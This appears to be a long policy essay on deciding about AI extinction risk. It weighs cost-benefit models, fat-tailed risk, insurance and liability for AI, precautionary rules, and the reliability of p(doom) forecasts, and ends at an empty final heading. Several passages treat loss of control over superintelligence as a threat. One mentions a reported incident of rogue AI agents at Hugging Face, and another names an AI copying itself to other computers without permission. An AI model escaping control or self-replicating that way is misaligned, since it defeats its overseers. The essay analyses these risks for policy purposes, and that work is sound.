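| Half as much each time | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much each time | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, infinite wealth adds little because wellbeing has an upper limit. Jones finds the 93 per cent unappealing and notes that most economists prefer the steeper assumptions. Longer lives matter much more. If AI halved the death rate, people could expect to live for 200 years instead of 100, and that gain does not shrink as they get richer.

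Here the model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. A forum post titled *The AI Dilemma*, which extends his work, included a table of the best length for a pause. In August 2025 its author announced a coding error in that table, a small example of model error in a calculation that readers could inspect. The error had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

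Together, the two papers support spending on safety far better than they support any decision about whether to build AI. The case for spending holds under most changes to the assumptions, but the acceptable risk of extinction ranges from 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending largely on an assumption about wellbeing that better forecasts of AI would not settle.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

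Jones told the Markus Academy (2023) that AI risk resembles climate risk because both have fat tails, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes falls too slowly for them to be ignored. The economist Martin Weitzman had already argued, in what he called his "dismal theorem", that fat tails could make cost-benefit analysis unworkable.

Suppose each extra degree of global warming doubles the damage. An analyst can calculate the expected loss by multiplying the damage at each degree by its probability and adding the results. If the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, 11 degrees is about 1,800 times less likely than 10. That drop far outweighs the doubling of damage, so the total is finite.

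Now suppose the probability falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the fourth power of the warming. Then 11 degrees is 68 per cent as likely as 10, and 21 degrees is 82 per cent as likely as 20. Each further degree doubles the damage but is more than half as likely as the one before, so it adds more to the expected loss than the previous degree did. The expected loss therefore has no limit.

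Scientists have to estimate the width of a bell curve from limited data, and uncertainty about that width can be enough to create a fat tail. If warming follows a bell curve centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance of more than 11 degrees is less than one in a quadrillion. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the standard deviation is really 4 degrees, the chance of such warming rises to about 1 in 44,000. Weitzman (2008) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that an analyst who averages over every possible width, with no upper limit, ends up with a fat tail. He found that learning from more data by the rules of probability makes the tail thinner but never turns it back into a bell curve.

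The theorem also requires losses that grow without limit. In the utility functions Weitzman used, each further loss of consumption does more harm as consumption approaches zero, and the total harm has no limit. He capped this harm at a level similar to the value of a statistical life, and showed that the amount people should give up today grows without limit as the cap rises. The answer then depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of cap rather than on the evidence.

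### Replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. The result does not hold if the distribution has a thin tail, or if there is a limit on how much people would sacrifice to avoid the worst outcome.

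Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, objected to the unlimited losses. He argued that if the harm from losing consumption is limited, the expected loss is finite even when the tail is fat, and that a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. Other critics complained that Weitzman left out the policies governments would adopt as the planet warmed. That objection is weaker for AI, where a catastrophe might leave no time to react.

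By 2011 Weitzman was defending less than the full theorem. In a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to their particular mathematical form. This concession does little to weaken his argument, because he had shown that an analyst can produce almost any answer by choosing how to extend a curve beyond the data, and his critics did not dispute this.

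The value of a statistical life puts an upper limit on the dollar loss from extinction. Eight billion lives at 10 million dollars each come to 80 quadrillion dollars, so eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is worth 80 billion dollars. Because these sums are finite, an economist can weigh the deaths of everyone now alive despite the dismal theorem. The theorem becomes a problem again when the calculation includes people who have not been born.

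### Discounting, future generations and tiny probabilities

Economists usually give a loss less weight the further off it is, reducing it by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. In a dispute over climate change, Nicholas Stern used 1.4 per cent and William Nordhaus suggested 6, according to *The Nordhaus Racket* (2018), a polemic against Nordhaus. A loss of 1 trillion dollars in 100 years is worth about 250 billion dollars today at Stern's rate and about 3 billion at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus wanted the rate to match what investors earn in the market. The paper *Discounting Nordhaus* objects that this gives society as a whole the preferences of people who own capital.

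The choice of discount rate matters much less for a catastrophe that might come soon. If AI killed everyone ten years from now, the loss would keep 87 per cent of its value at a rate of 1.4 per cent and 56 per cent at a rate of 6 per cent. People who expect a catastrophe within a decade or two can set aside the dispute over the rate, as long as they count only people alive today.

Counting future people greatly increases the expected loss from extinction. If the population stayed at eight billion and a new generation replaced it every century for a million years, 80 trillion people would live in that time. Without discounting, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 lives, or 800 million dollars at 10 million dollars per life. Anyone who could describe a barely possible route to extinction could then claim hundreds of millions of dollars to block it, and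 a longer future would justify more. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion risk from a one-in-a-quadrillion risk, yet that difference would reduce the justified spending from 800 million dollars to 800,000.

Giving the future more weight does not always favour caution, either. When Jones lowered the discount rate in his version with infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk fell from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent on his steepest assumption about wellbeing. But if AI also halved the death rate, lowering the discount rate raised the highest acceptable risk from 27 to 91 per cent, because a vast number of future people would enjoy the longer lives.

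Economists can avoid all this by leaving future generations out. Jones's spending figures mostly do so, and he cites similar work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending large sums without counting anyone unborn. The argument then works only if the risk is large enough to matter to people now alive. A 1 per cent risk clearly is, but at 0.1 per cent the best spending at Jones's starting values is zero. Experts' estimates differ by much more than that, although most of the AI researchers who answer surveys give figures above 1 per cent.

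### How insurers treat losses they cannot price

Insurers risk their own money, so their behaviour is a practical test of rough probabilities. Car insurance relies on past claims and independent losses. Insurers also need the event to be accidental, its cost to be measurable and the worst loss to be small enough for them to survive. A large nuclear accident did not meet these conditions in 1957, when American companies were planning the first commercial reactors with almost no record to learn from and little insurance available.

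Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability at 560 million dollars. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the American nuclear regulator, explain that insurers offered 60 million dollars of cover and the government promised the other 500 million. Power companies and their suppliers had indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit.

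The industry has since taken over the government's share. The owner of each reactor site now buys 500 million dollars of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to about 158 million dollars per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge. Together with the insurance, this comes to about 16.3 billion dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide whether to pay anything beyond that. It had the Reactor Safety Study at hand when it debated an extension of the system in 1975, and it has since extended the system to 2065.

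The price of the first layer implies a probability of a full payout. A site with one reactor pays about 1.1 million dollars a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. At that price, insurers would lose money if they had to pay the full 500 million for a site more than about once in 450 years. Their largest payout so far was about 71 million, for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

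Nuclear insurance premiums do not reflect the cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than 90 billion dollars of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service estimates that American law would limit the industry's liability for a similar accident at three reactors to 47.8 billion. Critics of the law, the Price-Anderson Act, call the difference a subsidy because nuclear companies do not pay for the risk they impose. Supporters reply that the act gives victims a secure source of money quickly. Congress made the industry insurable by limiting its liability, which removed the part of the loss that insurers could not price.

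### AI exclusions and proposals for a backstop

In late 2025, three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). Berkley's wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion immediately, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*.

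In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states by the middle of the year, although few had taken effect. Many older policies still cover AI losses.

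Insurers also have to consider whether many losses could happen at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thought the industry could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at one company. He worried more that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at the same time, because thousands of businesses rely on models from the same few developers. A car insurer would face the same problem if every driver in a city crashed on the same afternoon.

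Developers cannot buy enough insurance. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions. One of these insurers said in the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in the filing for its public share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

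Supporters of insurance think it could still make AI safer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite fire insurers who encouraged brick houses and car insurers who crash-tested vehicles. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the idea. Fires and car crashes happened often enough for insurers to learn from them, so these examples are good evidence that insurance could reduce everyday AI failures but poor evidence that it could reduce the risk of extinction.

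Some people in the industry want the government to back private insurance, as it did for nuclear reactors in 1957. The second layer of Price-Anderson would be difficult to copy because it spreads the bill across 95 reactors, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. To match the $15 billion that reactor owners pledge, six companies would have to promise $2.5 billion each, and a serious accident could bankrupt several of them at once. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* notes that opponents of any liability shield argue that developers manage their risks because they fear having to pay.

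Others would require companies to buy insurance before releasing a model. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to persuade an insurer with money at stake that the model was safe. But if no insurer sells cover for a catastrophe, a high minimum would amount to a ban, and a low one would leave catastrophic losses uninsured.

### Liability when nobody survives

Liability deters a company because it expects to pay for the harm it causes, but bankruptcy weakens that incentive. Shareholders of a company worth 2 trillion dollars can lose no more than that, which is one 40,000th of the 80 quadrillion dollars at which everyone's lives are valued. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* asks for licences and independent tests before a company releases a model, because nobody could pay for an extinction afterwards. An extinction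 would also leave nobody to claim compensation. The company's owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but only for the sake of their own few thousand lives.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way round this. Courts would impose extra damages after smaller accidents, to punish a developer for risking a larger catastrophe, and developers would have to carry insurance. But suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The expected cost of extinction is 8 trillion dollars. To make the developer bear all of that cost, a court would have to award 800 trillion dollars after the smaller accident, several times what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that and no insurer would cover it. Smaller awards would still make developers more careful, but they would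 reflect only a fraction of the danger.

Jones ends his paper on spending by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and put the money into safety research. They could collect the tax without waiting for an accident or for survivors to sue, but they would have to set the rate using the same rough probabilities.

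## The case for precaution without probabilities

Supporters of a precautionary approach want a decision rule that does not use probabilities when a harm would be total and irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is. The true risk of extinction may lie outside whatever range an economist tries, and nobody could correct the mistake afterward.

The idea of taking precautions without knowing the probabilities comes from environmental and health policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations text, a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse delay. This principle rules out one reason for inaction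 without specifying what a government should do.

### Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome

Philosophers most often propose the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. The government scores today's world at 0, a world made rich by AI at 100 and extinction at −1,000.

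| Option | If people can control the system | If they cannot | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Forbid it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the government would forbid the system without having to estimate how likely a loss of control is. A cost-benefit analyst would need that estimate, because on these scores allowing the system is better on average if the chance is below 1 in 11. Maximin also uses only the order of the outcomes, so the answer would be the same if extinction scored −1 million.

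Ignoring probability makes maximin a poor rule for ordinary choices. In the encyclopedia's example, one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, because 6 is better than 5. If each option's lower payment has only a 1 per cent chance, the first is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He borrowed from John Rawls, an American philosopher of justice, and would use maximin only when four conditions hold:

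- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance fits these conditions. A homeowner gives up a little money to be sure of avoiding ruin.

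Extinction is unacceptable on almost any view, and estimates of its probability are very unreliable. Critics who dismiss those estimates as guesses strengthen the case for maximin, because unreliable probabilities are one of Gardiner's conditions for using it. The condition about gains is harder to satisfy. Comfortable people may not care much whether AI makes them ten times richer, and Jones found that even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction if extra money soon stops adding to wellbeing. But someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about the gains, and would not accept today's world as a tolerable minimum.

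*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, rejects the idea that a single rule can capture precaution and offers several practices from navigation as a better match for people's intuitions. There is also a dispute about whether worst cases deserve extra weight because people dislike unknown odds or because they dislike very bad outcomes, even when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the dislike of bad outcomes as the better basis. On that view, the case for precaution would remain even if we learned that the chance of extinction was exactly 1 per cent. The odds would still matter, because a person can give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring everything else.

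### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Many texts state a stronger version of the precautionary principle than the Rio Declaration does. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), rejected this version because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. For example, superintelligence may cause human extinction, but if a government forbids it, people may die of diseases it would have cured.

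Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they tend to believe nature is harmless. The dangers of a new technology therefore stand out, while a disease it might have prevented seems to be nobody's fault.

The payoff table has the same weakness. The zeros in the "Forbid it" row are correct only if nothing else goes wrong. If a future pandemic could kill everyone unless advanced AI helped to stop it, that row would contain a −1,000 too, and maximin would no longer favor either option.

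The encyclopedia's reply is that most versions of the rule apply only to severe harms, and that the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. It cites the philosopher Daniel Steel, who found that in many supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had not regulated at all. In others they had taken mild, reversible steps, such as requiring a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Delay had often led to serious and lasting harm. Steel's explanation is that people who currently profit from an activity have more influence than those it might harm later. This could well be true of AI, but his cases are weak evidence for a ban on superintelligence, which would require far greater sacrifices than a warning label.

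Sunstein, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), accepted a narrower rule, under which governments should take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. His three grounds were that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that some probabilities are unknown. Only the last ground applies where there are no probabilities, since nobody can calculate an expected loss without them. Much of his argument therefore corrects careless cost-benefit analysis rather than replacing it.

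In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that regulators who do not know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later, which would be cheaper than a ban. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. For AI, governments could pay now for the power to stop, for example by recording where the largest collections of AI chips are and preparing to shut them down. This would help only if they noticed the danger while they could still act on it.

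### Taleb's argument about ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, wanted to define clearly which cases call for precaution. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) separated harm that stays local from harm that can spread and destroy a whole system. They judged that nuclear accidents do comparatively limited harm, which ordinary risk management can handle. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which they thought might cause harm worldwide. In such cases, anyone proposing an action would have to show with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe.

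Taleb and colleagues argue that analysts can tell whether a harm could spread by studying how the parts of a system connect, without estimating a probability. Past stability is a poor guide to whether harm could spread. Financial data, for example, looked stable from the 1980s onwards while banks became so dependent on one another that the shock of 2008 spread around the world. By the same test, an AI system that misreads scans in one hospital does local harm, but one that could copy itself to computers everywhere, or help someone make a contagious virus, could do harm without limit.

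Taleb and colleagues also argue that repeating a small risk of ruin eventually makes ruin likely. A gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table, however good the later bets would have been. If humanity runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. After 200 years it is 13 per cent. In Taleb and colleagues' example, a 1 in 10,000 risk also leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival after 10,000 repetitions, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance after 100,000. Each risk looks reasonable on its own, and the reasoning that justifies taking it also justifies taking the next one. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

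Taleb's later book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains why averages across a group can mislead. Suppose 100 people each visit a casino once, with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. About one of them goes broke and the rest are unaffected. If one person visits 100 times, the chance of going broke is 63 per cent. Humanity is in the position of the single visitor, since there is no second humanity to carry on. The book also ranks harms from one person's death up to the worst, the death of the whole ecosystem. This ranking conflicts with Jones's model, which counts only each person's own risk of dying.

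The 37 per cent figure depends on the risk staying the same every year. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over a century is only about 2 per cent. The risk from superintelligence might follow this pattern, with most of the danger in the first few years after it arrives, or it might grow as each more capable system brings a new and larger risk. The 37 per cent figure cannot show which pattern is right, because the calculation starts by assuming a constant risk.

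Taleb and colleagues also call the harm from extinction infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But by this reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is as bad as a one-in-two chance, and forbidding AI also has an infinite expected loss if it leaves any chance of extinction. This is a mathematical version of Sunstein's paralysis objection.

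They answer that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. That is reasonable for natural dangers. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the 3/*n* rule gives a natural extinction risk below about 1 in 100,000 per year. We have no such record for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which might kill everyone even if nobody builds superintelligence.

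### Bans and red lines for AI

Stuart Russell's barrier puts the burden of proof on AI developers, as Taleb and colleagues want. Some politicians would go further. Proposals before Congress in September 2026 included a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). Russell's barrier would let a developer proceed with good enough evidence, but a permanent ban would stay whatever the evidence. Maximin supports the permanent ban only if nobody could ever rule out a loss of control.

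Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines to the treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as "categorically intolerable, requiring prohibition rather than managed mitigation". A capability threshold lets a developer continue once it has added the right safeguards, but a red line does not. An army cannot defend its use of nerve gas by showing that the gas would shorten the war. A red line for AI might forbid any system from launching nuclear weapons, or from copying itself to other computers without permission. An inspector would only need to find out whether a system could do the forbidden thing, not how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

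The comparison with weapons is imperfect because governments banned chemical weapons and landmines after seeing what these weapons did to people, whereas nobody has seen what superintelligence would do. Red lines against particular acts, such as launching nuclear weapons, need much less foresight than a red line against a kind of system that does not yet exist.

Some people who want drastic action argue that the odds are known to be bad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, writes in *The Problem* (2024) that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Anyone who believes this can reject the system by cost-benefit analysis, without maximin. Showing that MIRI's estimate is far too high would not answer people who say that nobody knows the odds.

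### What evidence is enough

A rule against possible catastrophes needs some way to exclude far-fetched ones. Otherwise, someone could claim that radio signals will attract hostile aliens and demand that everyone stop broadcasting. Gardiner requires the outcome to be "realistic", and Taleb and colleagues require the risk to be "genuine". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, which might show that it is coherent, resembles something known or has precedents.

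Loss of control over AI has some small-scale precedents. Scribner reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after an incident involving swarms of rogue AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the path from such an incident to extinction includes several steps that nobody has observed. A reasonable person can find this scenario more credible than the story about aliens and still be unsure that it justifies a ban.

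Resnik argues that a plausible threat need not be probable and may be almost impossible. This keeps probability out of the test, but it makes a ban that gives up large benefits hard to defend. If a plausible threat might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening, people will want to know how likely it is before they give up a cure for cancer. Judging AI a more credible danger than aliens amounts to ranking their likelihoods, and "near-certainty" about safety is also a probability, even without a number attached.

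Precaution therefore still requires a judgement about probability, but a rougher one than cost-benefit analysis needs. Jones's model requires a view on whether the risk is above or below 0.3 per cent, whereas a plausibility test requires only a view on whether the danger is credible enough to take seriously. People still disagree about which dangers are. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified organisms, while Sunstein suspects that strict controls on modified food sometimes create risks as large as those they prevent.

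The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that maximin is unnecessary even when nobody knows the odds, because an analyst can treat the scenarios as equally likely and calculate an average. In the payoff table, allowing superintelligence then scores −450, so the analyst forbids it without any special rule. According to the encyclopedia, equal odds give an illusion of control. They also depend on how the analyst lists the scenarios. If the analyst divides "people can control the system" into eleven versions, the chance of losing control falls to 1 in 12 and the average rises to about 8, so the analyst would allow superintelligence instead.

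### Lost benefits and less cautious rivals

Under maximin, making a catastrophe less likely also makes no difference. Suppose new safeguards cut the chance of losing control from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The average score for allowing the system rises from −10 to about 99, but the worst outcome is still −1,000, so maximin still forbids it. A developer could satisfy the rule only by making loss of control impossible, or so unlikely that regulators agreed to treat it as impossible. Britain's nuclear regulator does something similar when it accepts that an operator has "practically eliminated" an accident, and its decision depends partly on how unlikely the accident is.

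The minimax regret rule takes more account of lost benefits. The regret of an option is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Allowing superintelligence could bring a regret of 1,000 and forbidding it a regret of 100, so the rule forbids it. If extinction scored only −50, the largest regret from allowing it would be 50, less than the 100 from forbidding it, and the rule would allow it. The choice therefore depends again on how bad extinction is, which people dispute.

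Writing about climate change, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that a society should take precautions even without knowing the odds. Unnecessary precautions waste money, but failing to take necessary ones may make the Earth almost uninhabitable, which she considers far more unjust. With AI, however, unnecessary precautions might lead to deaths as well as wasted money. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would halve that number, a ten-year delay would lead to about 300 million additional deaths, or nearly 4 per cent of the world's population. A cost-benefit analyst who counted only people alive today would accept the delay only if it cut the chance of extinction by at least about 4 percentage points. Under maximin, a far smaller cut would justify the delay, provided that it removed the possibility of extinction.

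Scribner describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if all the companies slow down but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. The United States and China face the same dilemma. Maximin gives a lone company no reason to stop, because if a rival builds a system that nobody can control, everyone dies anyway, so the worst outcome is −1,000 whether the company stops or continues. Only a ban that covered every developer, and that none of them could secretly break, would raise the worst outcome to 0.

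A company that stopped alone might still lower the chance of a catastrophe, without removing it, by slowing the race or giving safety researchers another year. But if it stopped for that reason, it would be relying on an estimate of how much the chance would fall, and maximin doesn't require estimates of that kind.

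## The case that probability estimates should not guide AI policy

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distrust estimates of extinction risk and also oppose the restrictions that supporters of precaution would impose without such estimates. They made their argument in 2024 and republished it in 2026 with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* in AI as Normal Technology. By then "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, had become a common phrase in news reports. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction, though they think forecasting is useful in general and do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

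### Past cases, theories and track records

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by showing a good record of earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

Past cases are a good basis for estimating the probability of car accidents and a poorer one for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each description gives a different starting probability, but each has precedents. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will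 build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does when astronomers estimate how often large asteroids strike. Scientists can also work out how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, using nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. In 1942 physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. They knew enough physics to settle the question before any bomb had exploded.

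Some researchers have tried to supply a theory for AI, for example by predicting when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computing power as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it does not address whether people would lose control of it.

That leaves subjective probabilities, which differed by a factor of more than 100 in one large forecasting tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found stories instead of models. In one story, an AI system cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. Even a forecaster with a good model would have to allow for model error, and no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. The same is true of a reactor's fault tree, so this objection alone would also rule out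 much of nuclear regulation, although engineers can at least test physical parts of a reactor, such as its pumps.

### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggeration

A good record might justify trusting forecasters who cannot explain their estimates, but not on subjects unrelated to that record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this prediction, because skill at predicting elections has nothing to do with aliens.

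They also argue that a good forecasting record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. Forecasting competitions commonly use one of two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both.

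Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 per cent. One forecaster says so, and another says 1 per cent.

| Score | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event does not happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Logarithmic, event does not happen | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 6.9 | 4.6 |

The second forecaster exaggerates the risk tenfold, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 the mistake costs almost nothing.

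In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so the second forecaster overstates only about one in a hundred. The accurate forecaster's average advantage is about 0.000025 per forecast on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. The accurate forecaster would therefore need about a hundred million forecasts to stand out on the logarithmic score and about a trillion on the Brier score.

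These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99 per cent of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would usually be enough to show who was better. A judge who looked only at rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 3/*n* rule suggests that the forecasts are too high. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". But track records are still weak evidence about extinction by AI, because nobody has 300 similar events, and a forecaster who was accurate about 300 rare political events might still exaggerate this one.

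Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score if it happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to go higher. Scores like this one also reward people for reporting the average of their beliefs. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent should report about 3.4 per cent, although their middle estimate is 0.1 per cent. A cost-benefit analyst needs the average, so this is less of a fault than it seems.

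Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because of who makes them. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor do not examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions must justify them. A government that wanted the best estimate would have to look for errors in both directions.

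### Stated probabilities and accountability

Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vaguer forecast, and readers differ widely in how they interpret such words.

Hickman also thinks numbers show how people should change their minds. She imagines that one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance and the second had given it 80 per cent, so the first has more to reconsider. Hickman has the first person's estimate rise to one in a thousand, and readers can tell that this is too high only because she gave the numbers. The rules of probability allow at most a hundredfold rise after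 an event with a 1 per cent chance, which would take the estimate to one in 10,000. The second person's estimate could rise to 12.5 per cent at most.

Her best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some news outlets were still saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

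An invasion either happens by a certain date or does not, so forecasts of invasions can be checked. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* suggests judging a probability by whether observations can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. If someone puts the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent and humanity survives, that does not show the forecast was wrong, because it allowed a 70 per cent chance of survival.

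Predictions about smaller disasters avoid this difficulty. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast losses from AI of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check those forecasts and learn which forecasters understand the danger. Hickman's case for accountability is strong for cyberattacks of the kind she imagines. But it supports an estimate of extinction only to the extent that smaller disasters lead to extinction, and whether they do is again a matter of theory.

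### What a state owes to the people it restricts

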